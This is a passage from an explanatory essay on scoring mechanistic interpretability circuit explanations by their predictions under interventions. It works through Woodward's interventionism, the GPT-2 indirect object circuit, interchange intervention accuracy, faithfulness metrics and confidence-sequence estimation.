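# Scoring circuit explanations by how well they predict held-out interventions

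## Explaining a circuit by answering what-if questions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by the workings of its internal parts. They typically identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that they claim produces a particular behaviour. They find circuits by changing something inside the network or in its input and observing the output. A claimed circuit therefore implies predictions about what further changes would do, and one way to grade it is to count how many of those predictions come true. This way of grading reflects an older idea in philosophy. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), James Woodward argued that we explain an outcome when we can show how it would have changed if its causes had been different.

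### A circuit that picks the right name

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe these lists as parallel streams, one for each token position, that run from the bottom of the network to the top. At every layer, components read from the streams, compute something and add the result back. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then copies some of the information from the heavily weighted positions, which it is said to "attend" to. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. The numbers these components produce are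 the network's activations, which vary with the input, while the parameters set by training stay the same. At the top, the network converts the last position's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose a narrow behaviour, indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, which appears once, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this logit difference averaged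 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task to study when GPT-2 small goes wrong, partly because the answer is a single token and so is easy to score.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the repeated one and saying the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose follows the same steps, using 26 of the model's 144 heads. These heads are sorted into seven classes, three of which are central. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

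### Three changes, three questions

A researcher can ablate a component of this network by replacing its activation with an uninformative value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and pointed out that later parts of the network may rely on a component's average activation. They instead used the component's average over sentences made from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who did what to whom but preserves the grammar.

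Each ablation corresponds to a what-if question, such as what the logit difference would be if the Name Mover Heads passed on nothing about the names. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Under the three-step explanation it should have collapsed, since these heads write the answer. Heads that had contributed little before were now doing the copying. The researchers named them Backup Name Mover Heads and added eight of them to the circuit. They guessed that the model had learned to tolerate damage because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

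Activation patching is a subtler change, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher saves the activations from "The capital of France is", runs the network on the same sentence about Germany, and swaps in one saved activation. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the patched component holds information that the network uses to pick the city.

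Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs from a sentence in which the two names had traded roles. If these heads signalled that Mary was the repeated name while the sentence still repeated John, the circuit explanation predicts that the network would produce "John". The experiment confirmed this prediction: the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

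They then took the signal apart. It has a part that tells later heads which name to avoid (the token signal) and a part that tells them which position to avoid (the position signal), and with suitably altered sentences they could keep or invert each part separately. In six combinations the logit difference came close to

2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for an inverted one. With the position signal intact and a random name, the formula gives 2.31; the measured value was 2.45. With the position inverted and the name intact it gives −1.32, against a measured −0.99. The average error was 7% of the unpatched logit difference.

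Finally, a researcher can change the input. If the circuit finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, the model should make more mistakes when Mary also appears twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary in 23% of cases, against 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues caution that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also note that on these prompts the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis does not cover. The circuit therefore correctly predicted the change in output, although the explanation of how the model produced it was incomplete.

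### What Woodward asks of an explanation

Woodward defines an intervention on a variable X with respect to another variable Y as a change to X from outside that can affect Y only through X. In his barometer example, a falling reading goes together with storms because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. If someone nails the dial to a randomly chosen low reading, no storm follows. The nail cuts the link between pressure and the dial without affecting the rest of the weather. A patch works in much the same way, because the patched heads no longer depend on the layers below them, while everything above still computes by the same rules.

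Interpretability researchers have adopted Woodward's idea and cite him for it. Millière and Buckner treat experiments on networks as a case of his interventionism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines the field as requiring explanations that trace a causal chain and yield testable predictions, citing Woodward, among others, for the first requirement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the what-if question for a network: given an input and the output the network actually produced, what would the output have been if someone had set a chosen component to another value and held all other outside factors fixed?

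Woodward calls these "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and he makes the ability to answer them the test of a causal explanation. When a gas is heated in a rigid container, the ideal gas law gives the new pressure from the new temperature and the volume. The law also gives the pressure at other temperatures and volumes, and for Woodward this is what makes it explanatory. He borrows a contrasting example from Wesley Salmon, in which no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, Mr Jones regularly takes them, and so Mr Jones does not get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but nothing would change if Jones stopped taking the pills. A circuit that includes heads that make no difference under any intervention has the same defect, however well it reproduces the normal output.

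An explanation can pass this test even if it is approximate and holds only within limits. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a formula on which a plant's height is roughly a fixed multiple of the water it gets plus a fixed multiple of the fertilizer. The formula is not a law of nature, and it fails for a flooded plant. Within its limits, though, a gardener can use it to predict what more water would do, and for Hitchcock and Woodward that is enough to explain the height, if only minimally. The two-signal formula for GPT-2 small is similarly a rough weighted sum that holds for one network on one kind of sentence.

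### Depth as range

Hitchcock and Woodward judge whether one explanation is better than another by its range of invariance, the set of interventions under which its claims stay true. An explanation with a wider range can answer more what-if questions, so it is deeper.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* shows the difference in range with two force laws. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the pull of a spring stretched by X. It holds for moderate stretches but fails when the spring is stretched until it breaks. Newton's inverse-square law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the gravitational force between two masses at distance r. It holds across enormous changes in the masses and the distance, until the effects of general relativity become significant.

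Hooke and Newton explain different forces, so depth is easier to compare between two explanations of the same outcome. Galileo's law is that a body dropped from a height of h metres lands after t seconds, where h = 4.9t². For drops that are short compared with the size of the planet, Newton's laws give h = ½(GM/R²)t², where M and R are the planet's mass and radius. With the Earth's values, ½(GM/R²) is about 4.9, so both predict that a stone takes two seconds to fall 19.6 metres. On Mars, Newton's laws predict about three and a quarter seconds, but Galileo's law would still give two because it has no variable for the planet. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that the most fundamental way to gain depth may be to turn something the shallower law left in the background into a variable.

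Other items on Hitchcock and Woodward's list of seven ways to improve an explanation bear more directly on circuits. They imagine a version of Galileo's law with an added term that is zero at a few chosen heights and large in between. Tests at only those heights would find no error, but Hitchcock and Woodward deny that the altered law explains anything, and they suggest that a generalization has to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. They also note that how a variable gets its value can matter. If the plant gets a season's water all on the last day, it will not grow as the formula predicts, although the total is the same. Replacing a head's output with zero differs in a similar way from replacing it with an average. A deeper explanation can also be less accurate, since a crude formula fitted to local data may predict better within that range than a deep theory.

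Two explanations can be ranked by the range of changes they survive only when one range contains the other. Woodward takes an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. The relation between a car's gas pedal and its speed holds on a flat, dry road. Anything that would upset the engineering principles behind the engine would also upset that relation, but a hill or a dirty spark plug upsets only the relation. The engineering explanation is therefore deeper, because its range contains the other. When neither range contains the other, Woodward relies on judgement about which interventions matter in a given science. He observes that economists care whether a regularity survives a change in prices, but hardly at all whether it survives surgery on buyers' brains.

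### Why wider scope does not help

Hitchcock and Woodward deny that an explanation becomes deeper by applying to more things, which they call scope. For example, Galileo's law and Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, can be joined into one statement that covers both falling stones and enclosed gases. (Hitchcock and Woodward use the Boyle-Charles law, which also includes temperature.) The joint statement explains no more than Galileo's law about why a stone took three seconds to fall, because Boyle's law adds no factor on which the fall depends. Newton's laws also cover more systems than Galileo's, but they are deeper because they can answer the question about Mars.

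They also make the point with biological neural circuits. Suppose one circuit occurs in animals from snails to humans and another in a single species of snail. If the descriptions of both circuits hold under exactly the same interventions, the description of the more common circuit is no deeper than the other. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, and found that a few heads directly drive the output there too, though not all of them attend to the two names. A perfect match between the two models would have widened the scope of their explanation without adding anything about what the output of GPT-2 small depends on. A new prompt, by contrast, changes a variable of the same network, its input, so an explanation that still holds for new prompts has gained range.

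### Counting correct answers

One way to score a circuit explanation is to use it to predict the results of many interventions on the network, then run those interventions. The share of correct predictions serves as a measure of the explanation's depth. Interchange intervention accuracy, the best-known score of this type, applies this method to patched activations.

An explanation must be scored on interventions that weren't used to build it. For example, Wang and colleagues derived the two numbers in the two-signal formula from the same six results that the formula reproduces. Its small error therefore shows that a weighted sum fits those six results, but not how well it would predict a seventh.

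An intervention can be held out from the search for a circuit in two ways. Interventions come in families, defined by where they act, what value they insert and what kind of inputs they use. A held-out pair test uses new inputs with a family that helped find the circuit. For example, someone who found a circuit by patching the S-Inhibition Heads could patch the same heads on sentences with new names. A held-out family test uses a kind of intervention that played no part in the search, such as removing a different set of heads or making Mary appear twice in the sentence. This better tests whether the explanation extends beyond the evidence used to find it.

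An explanation may answer many what-if questions correctly only because of the kinds of questions that were tested. The indirect-object circuit gives reason for this concern. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, on prompts in which both names occur twice. The circuit did far better than the full model it was supposed to explain. In the full model, one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". The ablations cut off what this head receives from every position except the second "John", so it suppressed the wrong name more cleanly than it does in the full model. This distortion does not appear on the original prompts, where only one name repeats, so testing more prompts of that kind would not have revealed it.

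Correct predictions on more interventions may not single out one explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that one behaviour can have many incompatible explanations that are all predictive and causally aligned with the network's internal states, but that posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two such explanations correctly predict the result of every tested intervention, they score equally, and only an intervention on which their predictions differ could show which applies more widely.

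## How the score is defined, computed and estimated

Before anyone can count correct predictions, they have to decide which what-if questions to ask and how often to ask each kind. An evaluator chooses a distribution D of inputs, for example sentences generated from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, and a distribution Π of interventions, for example the ablation of one randomly chosen attention head. They choose an outcome to compare, such as the network's top token or a logit difference, and a rule s that rates the agreement between two outcomes from 0 to 1. The score of an explanation E of a network N is then

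S(E) = average of s(E(x, i), N(x, i)), over x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

Here N(x, i) is the network's outcome on input x under intervention i, and E(x, i) is the outcome the explanation predicts. If Π sometimes draws "no intervention", the score also covers the network's ordinary behaviour.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts most of the scores that interpretability researchers use into this form and treats D and Π as part of the claim, so an explanation has fidelity only under a stated choice of inputs and interventions. In Woodward's terms, an explanation might fail under many interventions that are never drawn from Π without its score falling.

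### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, applies when the explanation is a simple causal model with named variables and an alignment map ties each variable to some of the network's activations. The evaluator picks two inputs, a base and a source. They run the network on the base, but give the aligned activations the values they have on the source. They make the same swap in the causal model and check whether the two outputs match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score for a variable V over all n possible inputs as

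IIA(V) = (number of ordered pairs (base, source) on which the outputs match) / n²

This is the general score with D uniform over bases, Π uniform over sources, and an agreement rule that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes

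h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
O = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network outputs "true" if O is above zero. This happens only when both inputs are true, where O is 0.05, so the network computes AND without error. The proposed causal model has variables V₁ and V₂, which copy the first and second inputs, and an output V₁ AND V₂. The alignment map pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂.

Take the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), and swap V₁:

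1. On the source, V₁ is true and h₁ is 0.45.
2. On the base, V₁ is false and V₂ is true, while h₁ is 0.05 and h₂ is 0.5.
3. The evaluator reruns the base with V₁ set to true in the causal model and h₁ set to 0.45 in the network.
4. The causal model now outputs true AND true, which is true. The network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and answers "false".

The outputs differ, so this pair scores 0. They differ because the swap removes a small contribution of 0.05 that each hidden unit gets from the other unit's input. When both inputs are true, the network passes its threshold only with both contributions, and nothing in the causal model corresponds to them.

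Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps in all. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for a single step on a failed swap. This raised its IIA to 100% without changing its answers on the four ordinary inputs, so those answers alone could not distinguish the network before the step from the network after it.

With the original weights, the network answers "true" after only two of the 32 swaps, the two in which base and source are both (true, true) and the swap changes nothing. Always guessing "false", which requires no knowledge of the network's internals, would therefore score 30 out of 32, or 93.75%. The AND model scores only 81.25% on the swaps, although it describes the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. An IIA should therefore be compared with a baseline, which depends on how often each answer comes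 up under the chosen swaps.

The swap in the example also puts the network in a state that no input could produce, with h₁ at 0.45 and h₂ at 0.5. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer patching to other interventions partly because it sets components only to values they would actually take. That is true of each component individually, but no input may produce those values together.

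The same procedure works on language models. In one test that Mueller and colleagues describe, the base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=". The causal model adds column by column, with a variable for the carried one. The base needs a carry and the source does not, so replacing the base's carry value with the source's changes the causal model's output from 42 to 32. If the language model also outputs 32 after the evaluator replaces the aligned activations with those from the source, the pair counts in favour of the explanation.

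With a source such as "28+47=", which also needs a carry, the prediction would have been 42 with or without the swap, so a network in which the chosen activations did nothing would have passed. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling of sources can leave out the settings that matter, and they choose their pairs to tell variables apart. They also drop every example on which the model gets the base or the source wrong without any intervention. This makes the swaps easier to interpret, but it limits the score to describing the network on inputs it already gets right.

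Geiger and colleagues show that if every possible pair matches, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to that variable. Nobody can run every pair on a language model, so researchers test a sample. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that a high IIA therefore supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not establish an abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also allows an interchange intervention to set several groups of variables at once, each to its value on a different source, so evaluators can run many more tests of the same explanation.

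Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) always scores a causal model and an alignment map together. Researchers now often train the map to raise this score, as in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

### Faithfulness

Many circuits come without a causal model. The researcher claims only that certain components do the work, which implies a simpler prediction: if someone ablates everything else, the behaviour will remain. Mueller and colleagues measure how much of it remains with

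f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The measure m is usually the average logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)), where m(C) is the value with only the circuit intact, m(∅) is the value with every component ablated, and m(N) is the value in the full network. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with everything ablated, and 1 means it matches the full network.

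In the general scheme, Π here contains a single intervention, the ablation of everything outside C, and the explanation predicts that the logit difference will not change. But f is a ratio of two averages rather than an average of agreements, so errors on different prompts can cancel. For example, the full network might have a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts, and the fully ablated network 0. If the circuit gives 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, its average is 2 and its faithfulness is 1, although it matches the network on neither prompt. Asiaee instead computes the ratio for each prompt and cuts it off at 0 and 1 before averaging, which gives 0.75. If each prompt's score were 1 minus the distance between its ratio and 1, the average would be 0.5.

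Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a misreading) scored 3.48, while a circuit for another type scored 0.20. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) attributes scores above 1 to attention heads that push the output away from the right answer, since a circuit without them can outperform the full model.

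Whether a circuit that outperforms the network counts as a success depends on what the researcher wants. Mueller and colleagues found that the literature mixed up two aims, finding circuits that perform well and finding circuits that behave like the network, so they split faithfulness into two measures. Both plot f against circuit size for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, so values of f above 1 raise the score. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line at f = 1, so values above 1 make the score worse. The distance is better for scoring explanations, because a circuit that outperforms the network does not predict its behavior accurately.

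Faithfulness also leaves open whether the network depends on the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore ablate the circuit itself as well, and compute what they call completeness:

completeness(C) = (m(N without C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a completeness of 0, because removing it removes all of the behaviour. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reverse this score so that higher is better, and call it "kill". Kill is 1 minus completeness if both are measured with the same ablation method. A circuit could get a high kill score merely by containing components that the network needs for every task. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also remove the circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage to those tasks from the damage to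 the target task.

### What an evaluator can hold out

A researcher who has found a circuit with one set of experiments can test it on others by holding out input pairs, intervention sites, replacement values or input distributions. Each choice tests a different kind of generalisation.

Holding back input pairs is standard practice. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They built each circuit from 300 pairs of sentences and scored it on 40 others. Chang and colleagues use separate sets of pairs to find the activations that match a variable, to tune the swap, and to compute the reported IIA. These precautions prevent a circuit from scoring well just by fitting the quirks of particular sentences. But the evaluator still intervenes on the same parts of the network, inserts the same kind of value and uses the same type of sentence,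 so held-out pairs test little of the explanation's range of invariance.

To hold out sites, researchers test an explanation on components, or combinations of components, that they did not intervene on while building it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) did this with small artificial networks whose workings he had designed. He trained a predictor on the results of ablating single components and a few pairs, then tested it on held-out pairs. Across 30 runs, as the number of pairs the predictor had seen rose from 4 to 56, its average error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and its rank correlation on the held-out pairs rose from 0.629 to 0.883. In a separate experiment on a network with known structure, the method recognised redundant components, which can stand in for each other, but did not reliably recognise components that complement each other.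 A predictor with a small average error can therefore still miss one kind of structure.

The effects of individual replacements do not simply add up in larger models either. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) measured these effects inside two mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. It then summed the effects to predict which combinations of replacements would matter most. The sums identified 69.2% of the most influential combinations in a Qwen model and 76.7% in a Gemma model. Summing the individual effects would therefore miss about a quarter to a third of these combinations even if every effect were measured without error.

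The researcher can also hold out the replacement value, for example by finding a circuit with average activations and testing it with activations from other inputs. This matters because the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

A new input distribution can differ slightly or greatly from the old one. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for indirect object identification with names and objects absent from the public data. A circuit that passes works for names other than "Mary" and "John", but the test sentences still follow the same pattern as the public ones. Wang and colleagues set a much harder test by making the name "Mary" appear twice, which changed the feature of the sentence that their circuit relied on.

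In interchange experiments the input distribution and the replacement value overlap, because the source input supplies the value that the evaluator inserts. Mueller and colleagues point out how much depends on this input. If the evaluator's alternative prompt replaces one of the original names with a random one, the circuit has to distinguish the indirect object from a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object. If an evaluator changes several of these choices at once and the score drops, they will not know which change was responsible, so varying them one at a time is more informative.

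New sites, new replacement values and substantially different inputs all make for held-out family tests.

### Two wrong accounts that get 31 out of 32

A toy network shows why the choice of family matters so much. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each true or false, and it computes

h₁ = a AND b
h₂ = a AND b
y = h₁ OR h₂ OR c

The two hidden units do the same job, so either can fail without changing the output. An evaluator tests all 8 inputs under four conditions: no ablation, h₁ set to 0, h₂ set to 0, and both set to 0. This makes 32 what-if questions.

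Under account A, only h₁ and c matter, so y = h₁ OR c. Under account N, no internal ablation matters, so y is always (a AND b) OR c. The full account is the one written above. The table gives the number of correct predictions under each condition.

| Condition | Network's actual output | Account A | Account N | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | (a AND b) OR c | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
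| h₁ set to 0 | (a AND b) OR c | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| h₂ set to 0 | (a AND b) OR c | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Both set to 0 | c | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | | 31 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

Both wrong accounts score 96.9%, but they fail on different questions. Both failures occur on the input where a and b are true and c is false. On the other seven inputs the hidden units cannot affect y, because either c is true and determines y, or both units are already off. Account A wrongly predicts that the output will switch off when only h₁ is off, and Account N wrongly predicts that it will stay on when both units are off.

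On single ablations alone, N scores 24 out of 24 and A scores 23, so an evaluator would choose N, the account on which the hidden units do nothing. On double ablations alone, A scores 8 out of 8 and N scores 7. The evaluator needs both single and double ablations to reach the full account, which is that the network can lose either hidden unit but not both.

N is also the baseline that any explanation has to beat. It contains only the network's ordinary input-output behaviour, yet it scores 31 out of 32. The evaluator can rescale the score so that N gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1, much as faithfulness assigns 0 to the fully ablated network. On this scale, A scores 0 and the full account scores 1.

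Scoring the questions on which the accounts disagree is better than scoring only those on which the intervention changes the output. In this network, A and N disagree on two questions, and each gets one right. The intervention changes the output on only one question, the double ablation with a and b true and c false, and A gets it right. Scoring only that question would leave out the easy questions, but it would also leave out A's false alarm, where A predicts a change that doesn't happen.

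The ranking of A and N also depends on how often the evaluator asks each question. Let q be the share of inputs on which a and b are true and c is false. Then

score of A = 1 − q × (probability of ablating h₁ alone)
score of N = 1 − q × (probability of ablating both)

If the evaluator ablates each unit independently with probability p, they ablate h₁ alone with probability p(1 − p) and both units with probability p². With q = 1/8 and p = 0.1, N scores 0.999 and A scores 0.989. At p = 0.5 the two accounts tie. At p = 0.9, A still scores 0.989 and N falls to 0.899. The network and both accounts are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because Π does.

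In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study this structure, which they call an OR gate, in real circuits. They point out that a circuit can be faithful with only one of an OR gate's inputs. In the toy network, the circuit containing only h₁ has a faithfulness of 1 on the decisive input, because the output stays on when the evaluator ablates h₂. Its kill score is 0, because the output also stays on when the evaluator ablates h₁.

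Chen and colleagues prove that the direction of the experiment also matters. Most searches start from an ordinary run and corrupt components one by one. This finds every input of an AND gate, since corrupting any one turns the gate off, but it does not find every input of an OR gate. A search in the other direction starts from a corrupted run and restores components. In the toy network, it finds both h₁ and h₂ because restoring either one turns the output back on, but it would miss part of an AND gate, where restoring one input has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches.

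GPT-2 small has a similar arrangement, in which backup heads take over from the Name Mover Heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from an alternative prompt and measured the effect on the logit difference. The effect was 0.14 for the Name Mover Heads and 0.74 for the backups, so anyone ranking the groups by this test would mistake the backups for the main mechanism. They then repeated the measurement while holding various later heads at their ordinary values, which stopped those heads from compensating. The effect rose to 1.16 for the Name Mover Heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups.

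Testing all combinations would settle such cases, but this is infeasible for a real network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are more than 10⁴³ possible sets of heads to ablate, and an evaluator can only test a sample of them.

### Estimating the score from a sample

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, which he published in July 2026, deals with the errors that sampling brings in. It estimates the average score over D and Π and puts an interval around the estimate. If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance and every test scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

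estimate ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

which contains the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence this is ±0.019.

Researchers usually check the score after a few hundred tests, continue if it looks doubtful and stop if it looks good. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, so that the n-th interval uses δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. The evaluator can then check the score at any point and stop whenever they like, but the interval is wider, ±0.046 at 5,000 tests.

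A second version recovers most of this loss by betting. To test whether the network and explanation could disagree as much as 10% of the time, the evaluator imagines a gambler who bets against that rate at fair odds. If the rate were 10%, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so once it has grown twentyfold, the evaluator can reject 10% at 95% confidence. Asiaee caps the bets so that each agreement multiplies the money by at most 1.05, which means twentyfold growth takes at least 62 agreements. It takes slightly more because the first bet is zero and later bets build up to the cap. In his experiments, rejecting a 10% disagreement rate for a "simplified" network identical to the original took 64 tests with the betting method and 889 with the simpler one. Asiaee also simulated an evaluator who checked the result after every 10 tests and stopped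 at the first favourable one. Both versions' intervals still contained the true value at least as often as promised.

Evaluators also tend to test more interventions like the ones where they have already found failures, which would skew a plain average of the results toward those interventions and away from Π. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If an evaluator draws an intervention three times as often as Π would, its result counts for a third as much. To keep any single result from dominating, the evaluator draws a fixed share of the tests, 70% in most of his experiments, from Π itself.

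The weights keep the score being estimated the same, but in Asiaee's experiments they did not reduce the number of tests needed. Over five runs, ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests to establish that a poor explanation scored below 0.70. A sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 118, although it needed fewer tests in three of the five runs. To certify that a borderline explanation scored above 0.90, ordinary sampling took 1,217 tests and the sampler that learned from failures took 3,800.

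Asiaee applied the method to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. He made simplified versions of the network that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, and treated each version as an explanation of the original. For each test, he took two images and copied the values of the remaining units from one image's run into the other's, each unit with probability p, in both the simplified and the original network. The score is the share of tests in which both networks then named the same digit. Variance-based pruning keeps the units whose activations vary most from image to image, random pruning keeps a random selection, and affine replacement uses a learned formula to make the remaining units stand in for the removed ones. The table gives scores for versions that keep 256 units.

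| Simplified network | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Affine replacement | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1 a test swaps about 26 of the 256 units, and at p = 0.5 about 128. The variance-based version can look like an excellent explanation or a poor one, depending on p. A network that lost half its units at random also scores above 0.95 at p = 0.1, so that test does little to separate a careful simplification from a careless one. The gap between their scores widens from 0.036 at p = 0.1 to 0.168 at p = 0.5. However, at p = 0.5 a layer takes about half its values from one digit and half from another, so it may be in a state that no image produces.

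A fourth version, which sets the unwanted units to zero, scores 0.105 at p = 0.5. That is about the chance level for guessing one of ten digits, whereas the chance level in the toy network is 31 out of 32. The agreement rule also affects the score under severe swaps. For one simplified network at p = 0.5, Asiaee got 0.674 when he compared only the chosen digits and 0.578 when he compared the full probabilities over digits, and the intervals did not overlap. At p = 0.2 or below, he could not tell the rules apart.

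He also scored circuits of different sizes for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. He started from a run on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's heads to their activations on the clean prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference came back. Three Name Mover Heads recovered 0.964 of it, and a circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972. With 2,000 tests, the betting method gave an interval of about ±0.005 around each figure.

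Adding ten more heads therefore improved the score by 0.008. By this score the three heads are nearly as good an explanation as the thirteen, yet they omit several classes of heads that Wang and colleagues include in their account of how the model finds the name. This is partly because the Name Mover Heads copy the answer into the output, so restoring their activations from the clean prompt gives the network a result that earlier heads have already computed. The score measures how much of the answer passes through these three heads, but it does not test any claim about how the answer got there.

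Asiaee cautions that when someone scans many circuits and reports the best, its high score is usually due partly to luck, so its interval is too optimistic. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of candidates, and he recommends reporting the corrected intervals beside the raw scores.

Asiaee states that his method certifies a finite-data estimate of a given score under a given Π. It cannot guarantee that the score captures the mechanism, or establish whether the explanation captures the causal structure at all. He recommends reporting results for several choices of Π, from weak interventions to strong ones. In the toy network, an evaluator who ablates each hidden unit with probability 0.1 could use his method to certify that account N scores above 0.99. The certificate would be correct, but on account N the hidden units do nothing, and further tests would only narrow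 the interval around its score.

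## Mathematical results on what a perfect score leaves open

Asiaee's intervals account for the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of swaps. If an explanation passed every possible swap, its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be 100%, and its causal model would count as a causal abstraction of the network. Even a perfect score would leave a lot open. Two groups of researchers have proved results about how much, and a third has searched networks small enough to list the rival explanations and count those that pass.

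### An alignment map for any algorithm

In the AND network, the alignment map paired the variable V₁ with the hidden unit h₁, and a swap replaced that one number. Researchers now usually allow more general swaps. They apply an invertible function to all the activations in a layer to get an equal number of new coordinates, replace some of these with those from the source input, apply the inverse function, and run the rest of the network. A swap replaces individual neurons if the function is the identity, while a rotation lets it replace the activations' component along a direction to which many neurons can contribute. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, however complicated.

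Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes it possible to align a network with any algorithm for the task it performs, so that every swap comes out as the algorithm predicts. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one by one. This is true of all finite strings of tokens.
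2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output follows from some setting of the activations.
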